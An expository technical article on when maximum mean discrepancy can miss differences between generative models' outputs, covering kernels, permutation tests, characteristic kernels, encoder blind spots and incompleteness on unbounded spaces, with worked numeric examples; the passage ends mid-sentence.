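# Can Maximum Mean Discrepancy Miss Differences Between Generative Models' Outputs?

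## What does maximum mean discrepancy measure, and how is it used as a test?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions, which statisticians estimate from samples using a similarity function. It is mainly used to test whether two sets of data came from the same source. For generative models, which produce images, sound or text by random sampling, the two sets might be a thousand generated photographs and a thousand real ones, or last month's answers from a language model and this month's. Nearly all the individual outputs will differ, so the test is whether one distribution could have produced both sets.

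Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026) point out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* that older tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compare cumulative distribution functions and so need data that can be ordered along a line. Photographs and paragraphs have no such order. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give the standard account of the kernel alternative in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. They look for a smooth function that takes large values on the first sample and small values on the second. If even the best such function has nearly the same average on both, the samples are hard to tell apart.

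### Kernels, mean embeddings and the distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two outputs. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, meaning that for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. This condition guarantees, as Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, explains, that k(x, y) is the inner product of two feature vectors in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. Lengths and distances then make sense even when the outputs themselves are strings or graphs. For vectors the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

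k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when the two outputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two outputs can lie and still count as similar. (Conventions differ: Schrab leaves out the 2, so a bandwidth of 1 there corresponds to about 0.71 here.)

Hold x fixed and k(x, ·) is itself a function, in the Gaussian case a bump centred on x. The average of these bumps over a whole distribution P is the mean embedding of P, a kind of blurred picture of where P puts its probability. Write μ for the mean embedding of P and ν for that of Q. Then

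MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ − ν‖

where the norm is that of the kernel's function space, which contains all weighted sums of bumps and their limits. (Its full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from a second form of the same quantity:

MMD(P, Q) = the supremum, over functions f of norm at most 1, of E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]

with X drawn from P and Y from Q. The two forms agree for a short reason. In the kernel's function space, the expected value of f under P is the inner product of f with μ, and under Q it is the inner product of f with ν. The gap is therefore the inner product of f with μ − ν. A unit vector makes that as large as possible by pointing along μ − ν, and the value it reaches is the length of μ − ν.

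The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. It is proportional to μ − ν, so anyone with two samples can estimate and plot it. Gretton and colleagues did this for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which a comparison of means and variances could not tell apart. They used 20,000 samples and a Gaussian kernel. Their witness function is negative in the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

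MMD is an integral probability metric (IPM), a family that Müller (1997) gave its current name in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*. An IPM is the largest difference in expected value between two distributions over a chosen class of test functions, and IPMs differ only in that class. Step functions on the line give the Kolmogorov metric. Functions whose slope never exceeds 1 give the Wasserstein-1, or earth mover's, distance, as McCarty (2025) notes in *Quantum-inspired probability metrics define a complete, universal space for statistical learning*. Functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel's function space give MMD. Recommending "IPMs instead of MMD" therefore makes no sense without specifying another class of functions.

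Enlarging the class of functions never decreases the distance, which Müller states as a lemma, but a very large class makes the distance hard to estimate. The set of all bounded continuous functions separates any two distributions, but Gretton and colleagues reject it as impractical for finite samples. They want a class rich enough that the distance is zero only when the distributions are equal, yet small enough that the estimate converges quickly as the sample grows. Kernels that meet the first requirement are called characteristic, and the Gaussian kernel is an example.

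### Computing it, with six numbers

The squared distance expands into three expectations, each an average of kernel values:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the third is the average similarity across them. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are the same and the sum is zero.

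With m samples from P and n from Q, the usual unbiased estimator replaces each expectation by an average over distinct pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Suppose the first sample is 0, 1, 2 and the second is 3, 4, 5, with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1. The kernel value depends only on the gap between two numbers:

| Gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
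|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel value | 1 | 0.6065 | 0.1353 | 0.0111 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |

Within the first sample the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so the average similarity is (0.6065 + 0.6065 + 0.1353)/3 = 0.449. The second sample has the same gaps and therefore the same average. Across the samples there are nine pairs: one with gap 1, two with gap 2, three with gap 3, two with gap 4 and one with gap 5. Their kernel values add up to 0.911, an average of 0.101. The estimate is 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.696.

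The witness function comes from the same table. At the point 1, the first sample's average bump has height 0.738 and the second's has height 0.049, so the witness function is the difference, 0.689. It is −0.689 at 4 and zero at 2.5, and it approaches zero far out in either direction.

A biased estimator also exists, which includes the pairs that match each number with itself. Those pairs always score 1, which raises the estimate here to 1.063. MMD can detect a loss of variety even when the means agree. For example, if the true distribution puts a third of its probability on each of 0, 1 and 2, and a generator only outputs 1, the squared MMD is 0.633 + 1 − 1.475 = 0.158, because the generator's outputs are more similar to one another than true samples are. However, the unbiased estimate can be negative, as it is for the samples 0, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 1, where it equals −0.026. It is correct on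 average over many draws, but the estimate from a single draw of three can be misleading.

### From a number to a test

The value 0.696 can't be called large or small on its own, because it depends on the kernel. Doubling the kernel doubles the squared MMD, so a larger value may reflect only a change of units, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes. The bandwidth matters even more. With σ = 100, the same six numbers give about 0.0008, because the kernel scores every pair as nearly identical. With σ = 0.1, they give practically zero, because it scores every pair as unrelated. Schrab shows that the value approaches zero for any two distributions as the bandwidth shrinks to zero or grows without limit. Reported values can also be misread because some papers, including *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), write "MMD" for the squared distance.

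The permutation test gets around the problem of units. It goes like this:

1. Compute the estimate for the two samples as they are.
2. Pool all the outputs, shuffle the labels that say which sample each came from, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Reject the hypothesis of equal distributions if the original estimate ranks among the top 5% of all the values, the original included.

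The test is valid because, as Giacofci and colleagues explain, the labels are arbitrary if all the draws came from one distribution. The original estimate is then no different from one computed on shuffled labels, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. This holds at any sample size and for any distribution, as long as the draws are independent. The 5% is the test's level, the maximum false alarm rate, which the analyst sets in advance.

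In the small example there are twenty ways to label three of the six numbers as the first sample. The original labelling and the one that swaps the two samples both give 0.696. The next largest value is 0.284, for 0, 1, 5 against 2, 3, 4, and the interleaved split, 0, 2, 4 against 1, 3, 5, gives −0.501. The p-value is the share of labellings that give an estimate at least as large as the original's, which here is 2 in 20, or 0.10. It stays at 0.10 for σ = 100 and σ = 0.1, although the estimates themselves shrink almost to zero. The test therefore does not reject at the 0.05 level, even though the samples do not overlap, because three numbers per sample allow too few labellings. With four numbers per sample, equally well separated, the p-value would be 2 in 70 and the test would reject.

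In practice, people sample the shuffles at random instead of listing them all. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, a 2022 paper on faster alternatives, gives the usual number as between 100 and 1,000. Each shuffle requires another evaluation of the statistic, and the computation per evaluation grows with the square of the number of outputs.

A test's level caps the probability of a Type I error (a false alarm) but not of a Type II error (a miss). The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and it depends on the difference, the kernel and the sample size. A test with 77% power against some change misses that change in 23% of attempts, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two distributions are the same. Liu and Gandy (2026) address this problem in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* with a test that treats the distributions as different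 until the data show otherwise.

### What people use it for

In work on generative models, maximum mean discrepancy is seldom computed on raw outputs. A pretrained network, the encoder, first turns each image or audio clip into a vector of features called an embedding. The kernel then compares embeddings, and the estimator combines the comparisons into one number. Every stage can lose information. If the encoder gives two different pictures the same embedding, no kernel can separate them. The encoder also sets the scale of the scores, so, as *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns, scores from different encoders are not comparable, and neither are scores from one encoder against different reference sets.

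Developers most often use MMD to rank generators by how close their outputs come to real data. The Kernel Inception Distance and CMMD for images and the Kernel Audio Distance for sound are all squared MMDs on embeddings. Developers also use these scores to check for mode collapse, in which a generator drops some kinds of output or varies less within each kind. A paper may offer a lower kernel distance as evidence that a change in training improved diversity. Papers typically report the distance in both cases, but Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, object that the value alone doesn't show which changes the kernel could have detected at that sample size. To find out, they ran the standard scores as permutation tests with 500 shuffles each.

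The third use is monitoring, which relies on the test itself. Companies sell access to language models over the internet, and customers cannot see whether the model has changed since they last used it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 altered instructions reached the chatbot Grok in three incidents, and that infrastructure faults at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Unannounced changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 such services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though it used the models' token probabilities and not MMD. Gao and colleagues did use MMD, with a kernel that compares the text directly by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. In the summer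 of 2024 they compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published, and the test flagged 11 of them.

### Room to escape

Two ideas from analysis come up often in discussions of what MMD can miss. The first is compactness. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact when it is bounded and includes its edges. Images with pixel values between 0 and 255 form a compact set, and so do all texts of at most fifty tokens, since there are only finitely many. The number line is not compact, and neither is the set of all strings of any length. In both of these, outputs can keep getting larger or longer without approaching any limit.

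The second idea is weak convergence, also called convergence in distribution. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to a limit when the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges to its expected value under the limit. For example, a generator that always outputs 1/n converges weakly, as n grows, to one that always outputs 0, even though the two never share an output. Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues (2020) choose this standard in *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* because under stricter standards such a pair would count as maximally different for every n.

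Weak convergence can miss a difference in means. Suppose a generator outputs n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, it converges weakly to the generator that always outputs 0, yet its mean is always 1. This is possible because weak convergence only requires the averages of bounded continuous functions to converge, and the mean is the average of an unbounded function. MMD with a bounded continuous kernel can miss the same difference, because it goes to zero whenever a sequence converges weakly. If the generator instead always outputs n, the sequence has no weak limit, because its probability moves off to infinity. This can happen only on a non-compact space, where McCarty proves that MMD is an incomplete metric, even with a characteristic kernel.

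### Four ways to miss a difference

The kernel may give two different distributions the same mean embedding. MMD is then exactly zero, and more data will not help the test detect the difference.

On an unbounded space, a sequence of generators can move probability out to regions where every test function is close to zero. The generators then get closer and closer to each other in MMD without converging to any distribution.

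With a bounded kernel, the effect of rare, extreme outputs on the distance depends on how often they occur and hardly at all on how extreme they are. Changing one output in a million therefore changes the distance by roughly a millionth.

With too few samples, the estimated MMD is no larger than the values that arise by chance when the labels are shuffled, even though the distributions differ and their true MMD is positive.

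## When is the distance zero although the distributions differ?

Some kernels give the same mean embedding to very different distributions. If a kernel scores every pair of outputs as 1, all three averages in the squared MMD equal 1, so the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 whatever the distributions are. For the ordinary dot product, k(x, y) = xᵀy, *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means, so it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean.

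### Characteristic, universal and strictly positive definite kernels

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that with a characteristic kernel, no two probability distributions have the same mean embedding, so the embedding loses no information.

Whether a kernel has this property depends on how it treats the difference P − Q. That difference is a signed measure: it puts positive weight where P has more probability and negative weight where Q has more, and the weights sum to zero. The squared MMD depends on nothing else:

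MMD²(P, Q) = ∬ k(x, y) d(P − Q)(x) d(P − Q)(y)

A kernel is integrally strictly positive definite if this double integral is positive for every nonzero finite signed measure, whether or not its weights sum to zero. Every such kernel is characteristic, because P − Q is a nonzero finite signed measure whenever P and Q differ.

A characteristic kernel can narrowly fail to be integrally strictly positive definite. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no", and a kernel equals 1 when both answers in a pair are "yes" and 0 otherwise. If one version of the model answers "yes" with probability p and another with probability q, the squared MMD is (p − q)². This is zero only when p = q, so the kernel is characteristic. However, a measure with all its weight on "no" makes the double integral zero, so the kernel is not integrally strictly positive definite. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues build the same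 kind of example on general spaces by multiplying a good kernel by a function that vanishes at a single point.

Adding the constant 1 to a characteristic kernel makes it meet the stronger condition too. The constant cancels out of the MMD, but it adds the square of the total weight to the double integral, so the integral can't be zero for measures whose weights don't sum to zero. The difference between the two conditions therefore never affects whether the MMD of two fixed distributions is zero, although it does affect which sequences of distributions converge on an unbounded space.

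Universal kernels come from a different problem, approximating functions. A kernel is universal if weighted sums of its bumps can approximate every continuous function in some target class arbitrarily closely. The class is all continuous functions on a compact space, and usually the continuous functions that fade to zero far out on an unbounded one. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2010), in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*, prove that a kernel that itself fades to zero is universal in this sense exactly when it separates all finite signed measures, so for these kernels universal and integrally strictly positive definite are the same condition. Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf (2016), in *Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, extend this equivalence to many other classes of functions, each with its own set of measures. The different names are mostly historical,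 and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues advise readers to think only about which measures a kernel separates.

Two weaker properties are easy to confuse with these:

- Some authors call a kernel universal if it can approximate continuous functions on every compact region, without any promise about the whole space. The sinc kernel, sin(x − y)/(x − y), passes this version. It separates any two distributions confined to bounded sets, but it is not characteristic on the whole number line.
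- A kernel is strictly positive definite, without the "integrally", if the double sum is positive for any finite set of distinct points with weights that are not all zero. The square of the sinc kernel satisfies this and still isn't characteristic. With such a kernel, the biased estimate of MMD is above zero for any two samples that differ at all, even when the true distance is zero. A positive estimate is therefore no evidence that the kernel is characteristic.

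For kernels that are mixtures of Gaussians of different widths, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that all these conditions coincide.

### A test based on the kernel's spectrum

None of these definitions is easy to check directly. There is a much simpler test for translation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the gap between two outputs: k(x, y) = ψ(x − y). Bochner's theorem states that a continuous ψ gives a valid kernel exactly when it is a mixture of waves,

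ψ(t) = ∫ exp(−iωᵀt) dΛ(ω)

where Λ is a finite measure with no negative weights. This is the kernel's spectrum, and it gives the weight of each frequency ω.

Distributions have a frequency description too. The characteristic function of P is φ_P(ω) = E[exp(iωᵀX)], with X drawn from P, and it determines P completely. (The adjective is the same as in "characteristic kernel", but this is a property of a distribution.) Substituting Bochner's formula into the double integral and changing the order of integration gives

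MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ [∫ exp(−iωᵀx) d(P − Q)(x)] [∫ exp(iωᵀy) d(P − Q)(y)] dΛ(ω)

The two brackets are complex conjugates, so their product is a squared length:

MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω)

Squared MMD is thus a weighted total of the squared differences between two characteristic functions, with weights set by the kernel. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use this to show that a bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel on ordinary space is characteristic if and only if its spectrum has full support, meaning that every open region of frequencies carries some weight.

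If the integral is zero, the two characteristic functions agree wherever the spectrum has weight. They are continuous, so if the spectrum has full support, they agree everywhere and the distributions are equal. If the spectrum has a gap, two different distributions can be at distance zero. Sriperumbudur and colleagues construct such a pair by taking a probability density with heavy tails and adding a faint ripple whose frequencies all lie in the gap. The tails are heavy enough that the density never drops below zero, so the result is a new distribution at distance zero from the original.

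The MMD with a sinc kernel can be zero even when two distributions differ substantially. The kernel's spectrum is flat between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Let q(x) = (1 − cos x)/(πx²) and p(x) = q(x)(1 + cos 3x), which are both probability densities. The characteristic function of q is a triangle over the frequencies from −1 to 1. Multiplying q by 1 + cos 3x keeps that triangle and adds two half-height copies centred on −3 and 3, where the kernel has no weight. The MMD between p and q is therefore zero, although p is twice as high as q at x = 0 and falls to zero at x = π/3, where q is about 0.15.

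The table shows the results of the test for common kernels in one dimension. The variable t is the distance between two outputs, and each spectrum is given up to a constant.

| Kernel | Value at distance t | Spectrum at frequency ω | Characteristic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−t²/2σ²) | exp(−σ²ω²/2) | yes |
| Laplace | exp(−t/σ) | 1/(1 + σ²ω²) | yes |
| Matérn | Laplace at smoothness ν = 1/2, approaching Gaussian as ν grows | (2ν/σ² + ω²) to the power −(ν + 1/2) | yes |
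| Inverse multiquadric | (c² + t²) to the power −β | a mixture of Gaussians, positive everywhere | yes |
| Sinc | sin(σt)/t | 1 from −σ to σ, 0 elsewhere | no |
| Cosine | cos(σt) | weight only at −σ and σ | no |

The cosine kernel gives distance zero between a generator that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 2π/σ. Isolated zeros in a kernel's spectrum don't cause this problem, because a continuous function that is zero everywhere else must be zero at those points too. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove that if a continuous translation-invariant kernel is exactly zero whenever its inputs are far enough apart, but not zero everywhere, it never gives distance zero between different distributions.

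Full support only guarantees that each band of frequencies has some weight, which may be tiny. For the pair p and q above, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a squared MMD of only about 0.002, because its spectrum has little weight near 3. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the kernel, for any positive threshold there are two different distributions whose MMD is below it. They construct such pairs by making the difference between the distributions oscillate fast enough.

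The guarantee also covers only the MMD itself, and it can fail if the formula is simplified. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real data. The Cramér GAN starts from the energy distance, which is an MMD with a characteristic kernel, but replaces one of the two independent real samples in the formula with the point 0. If the generator always outputs 0 and the real data always equal some positive number t, the altered formula gives 0 + t − 0 − t = 0.

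### Why polynomial kernels fail

Bińkowski and colleagues also introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the cubic kernel

k(x, y) = (1 + xᵀy/d)³

on embeddings with d entries. This kernel isn't translation-invariant, so the spectrum test doesn't apply, but multiplying it out shows what it compares. With u = xᵀy/d, the kernel is 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³. The constant cancels in the MMD. Each power of u contributes the squared difference between one set of moments, that is, averages of products of the embedding's entries. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski state the result, which is exact for distributions with finite third moments:

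MMD²(P, Q) = (3/d)‖ΔM₁‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

Here ΔM₁ is the difference between the two mean vectors, ΔM₂ is the difference between the tables of average products of two entries, and ΔM₃ is the corresponding difference for products of three entries. Each squared norm is the sum of the squared entries of that difference.

KID therefore reflects a difference in covariance even when the means agree. With d = 2,048, the dimension of the Inception embeddings, the three weights are about 0.0015, 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The size of the tables partly offsets the small weights, since ΔM₂ has about 4 million entries and ΔM₃ about 8.6 billion. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski warn against judging a test's power by the weights alone, although the cubic kernel often missed changes in spread in their experiments.

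If all moments up to the third agree, every term is zero. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) makes the same point about KID and proves a stronger result about the older Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares only means and covariances. For every distribution that has finite second moments and is not concentrated at a single point, there is a different distribution whose FID from it is zero.

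### A fair coin against a normal distribution

Let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y follow the standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0, second moment 1 and third moment 0. They first differ at the fourth moment, which is 1 for X and 3 for Y.

In one dimension, the cubic kernel (1 + xy)³ gives a distance of zero between a fair coin toss, scored as 1 or −1, and a standard normal variable. The product of two independent tosses is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average kernel value is (8 + 0)/2 = 4. The average is also 4 for two independent normal draws, and for one toss and one normal draw. The squared MMD is therefore 4 + 4 − 2 × 4 = 0, even though the toss takes only two values and the normal variable has probability zero of taking either.

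The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 can. Its three averages are:

- Two coin tosses: (1 + e⁻²)/2 = 0.5677, because the tosses agree half the time and lie 2 apart the other half.
- Two normal draws: 1/√3 = 0.5774.
- One of each: e^(−1/4)/√2 = 0.5507.

The squared MMD is 0.5677 + 0.5774 − 2 × 0.5507, or about 0.044.

The bandwidth still matters. With σ = 10 the squared MMD falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁹, because in the spectral formula a wide Gaussian kernel has nearly all of its spectrum near ω = 0. The coin's characteristic function, cos ω, and the normal's, exp(−ω²/2), differ by only about ω⁴/12 in that region. Such a kernel is characteristic, but in practice it is hardly better than the cubic kernel at distinguishing this pair.

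Polynomial kernels of higher degree also miss some differences. A degree-four kernel would separate the coin from the normal, since it also compares fourth moments, but it would fail on some other pair. Pascal's triangle gives a way to construct such pairs. The row 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 provides weights for the numbers 0 to 4. Suppose one generator outputs 0, 2 and 4 with probabilities 1/8, 6/8 and 1/8, and another outputs 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each. Both have first three moments of 2, 5 and 14, so the cubic kernel gives a distance of zero even though the two generators never produce the same output. The next row gives a pair that a degree-four kernel can't separate, and each later row does the same for the next degree.

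A polynomial kernel always has this weakness because it reduces a distribution to a finite list of averages. The kernel that Gao and colleagues used on text fails for a similar reason, since it compares only how often each token appears at each position. Other kernels built from the dot product can avoid this weakness. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that an infinite power series in xᵀy with every coefficient positive, such as exp(xᵀy), is universal on every compact set.

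An exact match of three moments is unlikely in real evaluations, where a low but nonzero score is the more common worry. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID to compare predicted and real microscope images, warns that a model can score well by staying close to common kinds of cell and missing rare ones. Missing rare cells would usually change the covariance too, so the true KID would be above zero, but the difference might be too small to notice.

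### Differences lost in the embedding

Even a characteristic kernel can give zero for different distributions if an encoder comes before it. Call the encoder h. Bińkowski and colleagues note that there are two equivalent ways to describe the calculation. One can apply a kernel k to the embeddings, or apply the combined kernel

K(x, y) = k(h(x), h(y))

to the raw outputs. The combined form makes the problem easy to see. If h gives the same vector to two different images a and b, then K scores them identically against every other image. A generator that always outputs a is at distance zero from one that always outputs b. K is then not characteristic on images, however good k is on vectors.

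The encoder can also give the same embeddings to distributions that differ in variety. Suppose the real data are the fair coin above and the encoder is h(x) = |x|. A collapsed generator that outputs only +1 then has the same embeddings as the real data, all equal to 1, so the distance is exactly zero for every kernel, bandwidth and sample size. A less artificial example is a text encoder that only counts how often each word occurs, which gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same vector.

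If k is characteristic, MMD is zero exactly when the embeddings have the same distribution. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generated radiology images, averages Gaussian kernels of several bandwidths, which keeps the kernel characteristic because adding spectra can't create a gap. It describes the squared MMD as zero if and only if the two distributions are identical. That is true of the unit-length embeddings that the kernel compares, but it doesn't follow for the images. Chen more carefully describes the permutation test as a test of whether the embedded distributions can be told apart.

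InceptionV3, the network behind KID, must give some different images the same embedding. It takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which need about 2.1 million bits at 8 bits per colour value, while its 2,048 features take 65,536 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. There are therefore far more possible images than possible embeddings. But most of the possible images are noise that no useful generator would produce, so this doesn't show that an encoder merges differences anyone cares about. That depends on the encoder and has to be checked by experiment. Bińkowski and colleagues think that fixed encoders are easy to trick, and they point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

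Researchers who train generators with MMD have tried to design methods that avoid this problem. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes a method that applies the Gaussian kernel to the outputs of an injective function, which never maps different inputs to the same value, and trains that function to maximize the discrepancy. Pretrained encoders used for evaluation are not guaranteed to be injective.

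If an encoder applies the same rule to every output, two models whose embeddings have different distributions must also have different output distributions. So a valid test that finds a difference between the embeddings is evidence that the raw outputs differ. A distance of zero is evidence only about the features the encoder kept, because the encoder can discard the features that differ.

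## What goes wrong on an unbounded space even with a characteristic kernel?

On an unbounded space, a general construction can make the MMD between two distributions arbitrarily small, even when the kernel is characteristic and the distributions have no outputs in common. The same construction produces sequences of generators that get closer and closer to one another in MMD but don't converge to any distribution.

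### Spreading probability over distant points

The recipe works for any continuous kernel whose functions vanish at infinity, meaning that each function in the kernel's function space is close to zero everywhere outside some compact region. The Gaussian, Laplace, Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels all have this property. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues choose n points, one at a time:

1. Take any point x₁. Outside some compact region, every point's similarity to x₁ is below 1/n.
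2. Take x₂ outside that region, which is always possible because the whole space is not compact. Outside some larger compact region, every point's similarity to both x₁ and x₂ is below 1/n.
3. Take x₃ outside the larger region, and go on in the same way up to xₙ.
4. Let the distribution Pₙ give each of the n points probability 1/n.

The squared norm of Pₙ's mean embedding is the average similarity of two independent draws from Pₙ. With probability 1/n the two draws are the same point, and their similarity is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Otherwise their similarity is below 1/n. The squared norm is therefore less than 2/n, and almost exactly 1/n if the points are very far apart. On the number line with σ = 1, a spacing of 10 is ample, since neighbouring points then have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

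Now take two generators. Generator A outputs one of the n values 0, 20, 40, … with equal probability, and generator B outputs one of the n values 10, 30, 50, … with equal probability. The average similarity within each is 1/n, and the average similarity across them is practically zero, so

MMD²(A, B) ≈ 1/n + 1/n − 0 = 2/n

For n = 10,000, the squared MMD between A and B is 0.0002 and the MMD is 0.014. By comparison, a generator that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 10 have a squared MMD of 2 and an MMD of 1.41. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, is at its maximum of 1 for both pairs. It is 1 for A and B because A's output is a multiple of 20 with probability 1 and B's with probability 0.

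MMD and total variation differ here because MMD only allows test functions with a norm of at most 1. A function that separates A from B has to be high at each of A's 10,000 values and low at each of B's. The obvious candidate adds a bump at every value of A and subtracts one at every value of B. Its expected value is 1 under A and −1 under B, a gap of 2. Its 20,000 bumps hardly overlap, so its squared norm is about 20,000 and its norm is about 141. Dividing it by 141 to meet MMD's limit shrinks the gap to 0.014. Total variation has no such limit, so it allows a function that jumps between high and low as often as necessary.

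A difference can be detectable even when the MMD is small. A sample of N outputs from A has about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/n, so the expected number of matching pairs is about N²/(2n), and the same holds for B. No output of A matches an output of B. With n = 10,000 and N = 1,000, there are about 50 matching pairs within each sample and none across the two. A random shuffle of the labels would put about half of those 100 pairs across the samples, while the original labelling puts none there, so the permutation test rejects. With N = 100, each sample contains on average only half a matching pair, and the test will usually miss the difference.

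### A sequence with nothing to converge to

Let Pₙ now be the uniform distribution on the first n multiples of 10. Its mean embedding has a norm of about 1/√n, so by the triangle inequality the MMD between Pₙ and Pₘ is at most about 1/√n + 1/√m. From n = 10,000 onwards, no two members of the sequence are more than about 0.02 apart, and from n = 1,000,000 onwards this bound falls to about 0.002. These distances alone would suggest that the sequence converges.

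The mean embeddings converge to the zero function, which is not the mean embedding of any probability distribution. With the Gaussian kernel, a mean embedding is an average of functions that are positive everywhere, so it is positive everywhere too. With any integrally strictly positive definite kernel, the squared norm of a mean embedding is the double integral of the kernel against a nonzero measure, which is positive by the definition of such kernels. The sequence is therefore Cauchy under MMD but has no limit among probability distributions, so MMD is an incomplete metric on probability distributions over the number line.

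It is also possible for only part of the probability to escape. Suppose a generator draws from a fixed distribution Q half of the time and from Pₙ the other half. As n grows, the generator's mean embedding approaches half of Q's, which represents a measure with total weight ½. McCarty proves that this happens on any locally compact but non-compact space with a kernel whose functions vanish at infinity. The zero function is then a limit of mean embeddings, and because any mixture of two distributions is a distribution, the embedding of every scaled-down distribution is also a limit.

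Saldi and Yüksel (2025), in *Kernel Mean Embedding Topology*, find the same loss for rules that assign a distribution of outputs to each input. (These rules are called "stochastic kernels", but they are unrelated to the kernels that measure similarity.) A sequence of such rules can converge, in terms of mean embeddings, to a rule whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Tightness prevents this loss. A sequence of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact region holds at least 1 − ε of the probability of every member. The sequence Pₙ is not tight, because any bounded stretch of the line eventually holds almost none of the probability.

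### Can a better kernel make the metric complete?

McCarty answers this with a theorem about a much larger family of distances than MMD. Suppose that one represents each distribution on a non-compact space by a vector, in such a way that

- a mixture of distributions goes to the same mixture of their vectors, and
- a sequence of distributions converges weakly to a distribution exactly when its vectors converge to that distribution's vector.

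If the vectors lie in a reflexive Banach space, such as any Hilbert space, then the distance between them is an incomplete metric on distributions. A Banach space is a complete normed vector space, and it is reflexive if every bounded sequence in it has a subsequence that converges in a certain weak sense. Every kernel's function space is a Hilbert space, and mean embeddings respect mixtures because they are averages. The theorem therefore applies to every kernel whose MMD tracks weak convergence.

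The proof uses an infinite sequence of points …, x₋₁, x₀, x₁, … that do not accumulate anywhere, and the uniform distributions on x₋ₙ, …, xₙ. A limit of these distributions would have to give every point the same weight, which no probability distribution can do because the weights would sum to either zero or infinity. In a reflexive space, however, the vectors representing these distributions have a limit in the weak sense. By Mazur's lemma, suitable averages of the vectors then converge to that limit in the ordinary sense. These averages also represent probability distributions. If their limit represented one too, the second condition above would make the averaged distributions converge to it weakly, and it would have to give every point the same weight, which is impossible.

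The second condition is essential. Suppose we number all possible texts 0, 1, 2, …, put text 0 at position 0 and every other text n at position 1/n, and apply a Gaussian kernel to the positions. This kernel is characteristic, and its MMD is complete because the positions form a compact set. But as n grows, the MMD between a model that always outputs text n and a model that always outputs text 0 goes to zero, even though the two models never produce the same text. The metric is complete only because this sequence of models converges to the wrong limit.

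Another way around the theorem is to leave some distributions out. Rosenzweig, Slepčev and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein gradient flows of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with energy kernels*, study the kernels behind the energy distance,

k(x, y) = ½(|x|^q + |y|^q − |x − y|^q), with 0 < q < 2

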